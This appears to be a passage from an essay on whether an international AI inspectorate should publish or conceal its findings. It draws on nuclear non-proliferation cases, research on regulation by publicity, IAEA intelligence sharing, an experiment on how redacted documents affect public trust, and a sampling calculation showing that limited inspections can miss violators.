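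An AI inspectorate would care most about how publicity affects the company it names, and the evidence for that effect is weaker. The draft found that publicised workplaces improved too, but its sample was small. Johnson notes a theoretical reason for doubt: a firm that has already lost its reputation has less reason to improve if it gets few chances to show that it has changed. An inspectorate can reduce this problem by publicising an operator's handover of missing logs as prominently as its earlier refusal.

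The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) adds that the decline of unions and local newspapers may since have weakened the effect. The mechanism Johnson found may not exist in a country where the government controls the press and there are no independent unions. Publicity would then have to work through other governments, which may respond to news of a violation by breaking the rules themselves.

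### How publicity can spread a violation

Most research on international agreements assumes that exposing violations strengthens the rules, because other states can punish the violator and those that comply know they aren't being cheated. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, accept that this often happens but describe two ways publicity can weaken the rules instead. States may learn that violations are common and conclude that they will lose little respect by breaking the rule. Or they may learn that a particular rival has gained a dangerous advantage and break the rule to protect themselves.

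Their mathematical model has a violator, another state that might copy it, and a powerful government that detects the violation and decides whether to reveal it. That government should reveal the violation unless the violator would continue despite exposure and the other state would copy it.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose breaking an AI treaty would cost a state 10. If its rival has already broken the treaty, doing the same would also bring a security benefit worth 30, but otherwise it would bring none. If $p$ is the probability that the rival has cheated, the state breaks the treaty when

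$$30p > 10, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Suppose also that nobody can make a cheating rival stop. The table gives the average number of the two states that end up breaking the treaty.

| Chance that the rival cheats | Monitor reveals every violation | Monitor conceals every violation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Secrecy helps in the first row, where the state tolerates a 20% risk and so complies unless someone tells it that its rival has cheated. It backfires in the second row. Because the monitor never reveals anything, its silence doesn't reassure the state, and a 40% risk is enough to make the state break the treaty even if its rival is innocent. Carnegie and Carson concede that their own model has the same problem, since states that know a monitor may hide violations may start to suspect violations that don't exist.

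Announcing a refusal reveals less than announcing a violation. In the earlier example of 1,000 inspected parties, the chance that a refusing party had committed a violation was 31% without managed access and 64% with it. A state that breaks the treaty when this chance exceeds one third would keep to it in the first case and break it in the second. Managed access makes a refusal stronger evidence of a violation, and so riskier to announce.

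The risk is smaller if something will stop the suspected violation. If an operator's chips must be switched off when it misses a deadline, its rivals have less reason to react, and publicity is the better choice in the model. An inspectorate could announce the refusal and the shutdown together.

### What the nuclear cases can show

Carnegie and Carson tested the model against 13 cases of suspected nuclear weapons programmes, using declassified American documents. In five cases (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990), the United States concealed what it knew. In all five, American officials thought the state was unlikely to stop and that others might follow it. The United States revealed what it knew in the other eight cases, where at least one of these conditions was missing.

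By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and that they couldn't make Israel give it up. They worried that Egypt and Syria would seek Soviet nuclear protection and that countries farther away would refuse to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the programme quiet. Egypt's president had warned of an Israeli bomb as early as 1960, and the *New York Times* reported on the programme in 1970. American officials expected leaks, but hoped to preserve enough doubt to keep other countries from reacting.

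South Korea's programme was at least as alarming to its neighbours, but the country depended on the United States for trade, loans and military protection. American officials warned possible suppliers, leaked information to newspapers and threatened to withdraw support. South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976. The United States doubted that pressure would work on Brazil but publicised its programme anyway, because it thought the risk of a regional arms race was modest.

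These documents are good evidence of what American officials believed, but not that they were right, because nobody knows what Egypt or Japan would have done if Washington had confirmed Israel's bomb in 1969. Carnegie and Carson also count private warnings to other governments and authorised leaks as publicity, so they mostly studied whether to share intelligence at all, rather than whether to publish it. An inspectorate that sends its full report to every government but keeps the public version short would have done most of what they call publicising.

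The cases count against two other explanations for the pattern. Neither Iraq nor India was an ally, so the United States was probably not protecting its friends. It exposed Brazil and Argentina despite expecting to fail, so it was probably not trying to avoid looking weak. Carnegie and Carson admit that Pakistan fits more than one explanation.

Their theory may also help explain why public criticism is less risky for the European anti-torture committee. They note that human rights abuses seldom threaten other states directly. If the committee announces that police in one country mistreat prisoners, neighbouring countries have no reason to do the same in self-defence. News of a secret AI training run might give rival states such a reason, so the nuclear cases are probably the better comparison for AI.

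### Keeping sources secret

Governments may know about a violation that inspectors have missed, but hesitate to share the evidence because it could expose a spy or reveal how much detail a satellite can capture. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that an international body can solve this problem by using the intelligence while keeping its sources secret. They collected data on intelligence that governments disclosed to the IAEA. According to a summary of their findings, members shared more intelligence as the agency became better at protecting it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

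The increase in sharing is what we would expect if confidentiality works. The fall in undeclared facilities is harder to interpret, because the Cold War ended and the IAEA gained stronger inspection powers in the same period. Acton (2014) takes a similar view on the main point in *International Verification and Intelligence*. He thinks sharing intelligence is risky for both the agencies and the inspectorate, but that arms control can't be verified effectively without it.

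Secrecy has drawbacks even when it brings in more evidence. Governments that supply intelligence gain influence over an inspectorate, since they can report a rival's suspicious site and say nothing about an ally's. Outsiders can't easily detect this if they don't know where the tips came from. Secrecy can also extend to matters that don't need it. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, complained that specialists had spent a decade changing how IAEA safeguards worked without explaining the changes even to the agency's member states.

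The United States would probably supply much of the intelligence about Chinese AI data centres, and China would suspect that American agencies were choosing which sites to inspect. The inspectorate could keep each source secret but publish how many of its inspections began with a government's tip, as long as there were enough inspections that the number didn't reveal which ones. It could also let a reader with security clearance check whether it had ignored tips about particular countries.

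None of this is a reason to hide what inspectors found without such help. The research also concerns governments that volunteer secrets about *other* states, not states deciding whether to admit inspectors to their own data centres. The evidence on that decision is mixed. Twenty European states accept automatic publication of prison reports, but the European Commission reportedly feared that publicity would stop data centres from reporting their energy use. Neither example involves secrets as valuable as those in a military data centre.

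### How readers react to black boxes

If publication carries these risks, it matters whether a redacted report persuades anyone. Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues tested this in *Classified or Coverup?* (2016), using documents about TWA Flight 800, which exploded near New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators blamed an explosion in the fuel tank. Conspiracy theorists claim that a US Navy missile hit the plane and the government covered it up.

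About 2,500 people, recruited online, read a short article that presented both accounts. One group then read three official documents supporting the investigators. A second group read the same documents with black boxes that appeared to hide text but covered only blank space. A third group read old recipes instead. Everyone then rated several statements about the crash, and Nyhan and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 1 to 6, with higher scores indicating stronger belief in a conspiracy.

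| What people read | Average score | Share who leaned towards a conspiracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.60 | 26% |
| Documents without boxes | 2.32 | 18% |
| Documents with boxes | 2.52 | 24% |

The complete documents reduced the share of believers by eight percentage points compared with the recipes. Adding the boxes removed most of that benefit, even though they hid nothing. The remaining two-point reduction is small enough to be chance. But the redacted documents didn't leave people more suspicious than the recipes did, so there is no sign here that publishing a redacted report is worse than publishing nothing.

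People spent almost exactly as long reading the redacted documents as the unredacted ones, so they hadn't simply ignored the redacted ones. Those who were generally disinclined to believe in conspiracies reacted to the redactions at least as strongly as everyone else. An inspectorate therefore can't assume that its redactions will bother only people who would never have trusted it.

In a second experiment, Nyhan and colleagues told readers that the government had made the cuts to protect aviation safety and national security. Even so, readers of the redacted version were more suspicious than readers of the complete one. But this time both versions reduced belief in a conspiracy compared with the recipes. Giving a reason may have helped, but the two experiments involved different people, so it's hard to be sure.

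The participants weren't representative of the American public, and they answered within minutes of reading about an old accident. People may react differently to a current dispute with a foreign government. Nyhan and colleagues expect real redactions, which hide actual text, to cause more suspicion than the boxes in their study did. Nyhan (2016) sees the same reaction in the long controversy over 28 withheld pages about the September 11 attacks, which fed claims that the American government was hiding Saudi involvement.

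These results suggest that following the advice to mark every cut may reduce public trust. An inspectorate could instead publish a summary that doesn't show where material was removed. Readers might trust it more, but they would have less reason to, because they couldn't tell whether it was complete. It would be better to keep marking cuts but make fewer of them. A statement from a cleared reader might also restore some of the lost trust, but the experiments didn't test that.

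### Publishing little or publishing much

The case for publishing little is strongest when a report would reveal that a state is close to a dangerous AI system and that nobody can stop it. Its rivals might abandon their own limits within days. A heavily redacted version might do little to reassure the public, and the governments that could respond would already have the full report. The main evidence for this is the Israeli case and others like it, in which experienced officials took the danger seriously but may have misjudged it.

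One argument for publishing much of what inspectors find is that secrets about large programmes rarely last. If people find out that inspectors hid one violation, they will doubt every later clean report, including the accurate ones. Publicity can also improve the behaviour of companies that inspectors never visit. The evidence for this effect is better, because Johnson measured what employers did, while Nyhan and colleagues measured what readers believed. But neither studied a situation in which one report could set off an arms race.

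These arguments mostly apply to different kinds of information. Refusals, late answers and ordinary breaches are unlikely to start a race, so an inspectorate should normally publish them. It has good reason to protect its sources indefinitely. The hard cases are findings that a rival has gained an irreversible advantage. For those, a short, publicly announced delay is easier to defend than permanent secrecy, because it still gives governments time to arrange a response.

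### Trust that inspectors haven't earned

An inspectorate shouldn't judge its reports only by how much they reassure people. In the Flight 800 experiment, reassurance was a good result because the official account was well supported. If the investigators had been wrong, complete and confidently written documents might have reassured people just as well.

Before 1991, nuclear inspection relied too much on trust. The IAEA checked only the facilities that states declared, often in a cursory way, and had never carried out a special inspection of a suspicious site. Iraq had a secret weapons programme while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States knew something about the programme and kept quiet, and other governments learned how far it had advanced only after the Gulf War. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the agency, wrote that the agency had been "a beat cop with a blindfold"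 for states hiding such work, as Carnegie and Carson quote him. Carnegie and Carson think fear of further hidden violations may be one reason governments later gave the agency more power.

An AI inspectorate could mislead people in the same way without writing anything false. Suppose a country has 200 large data centres, five of which are breaking the rules. Inspectors visit ten at random and would certainly detect a violation at any site they visited. The probability that all five violators are among the 190 sites they don't visit is

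$$\frac{190 \times 189 \times 188 \times 187 \times 186}{200 \times 199 \times 198 \times 197 \times 196} \approx 77\%.$$

The inspectors would therefore probably find no violations, and could truthfully report that. They would need to visit 90 sites to have a 95% chance of catching at least one violator. Real inspectors would need to visit more, because they sometimes miss things and operators sometimes withhold records.

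A summary containing only the words "no violations found" might score well in a survey of public trust. Adding that ten visits would miss five violators about three times out of four would probably lower the score, but it would give readers a much better idea of how far to trust the summary. Researchers could test such summaries by showing people reports on both thorough and superficial inspections. The best format would make readers trust the thorough inspections more than the superficial ones, even if it lowered average trust.
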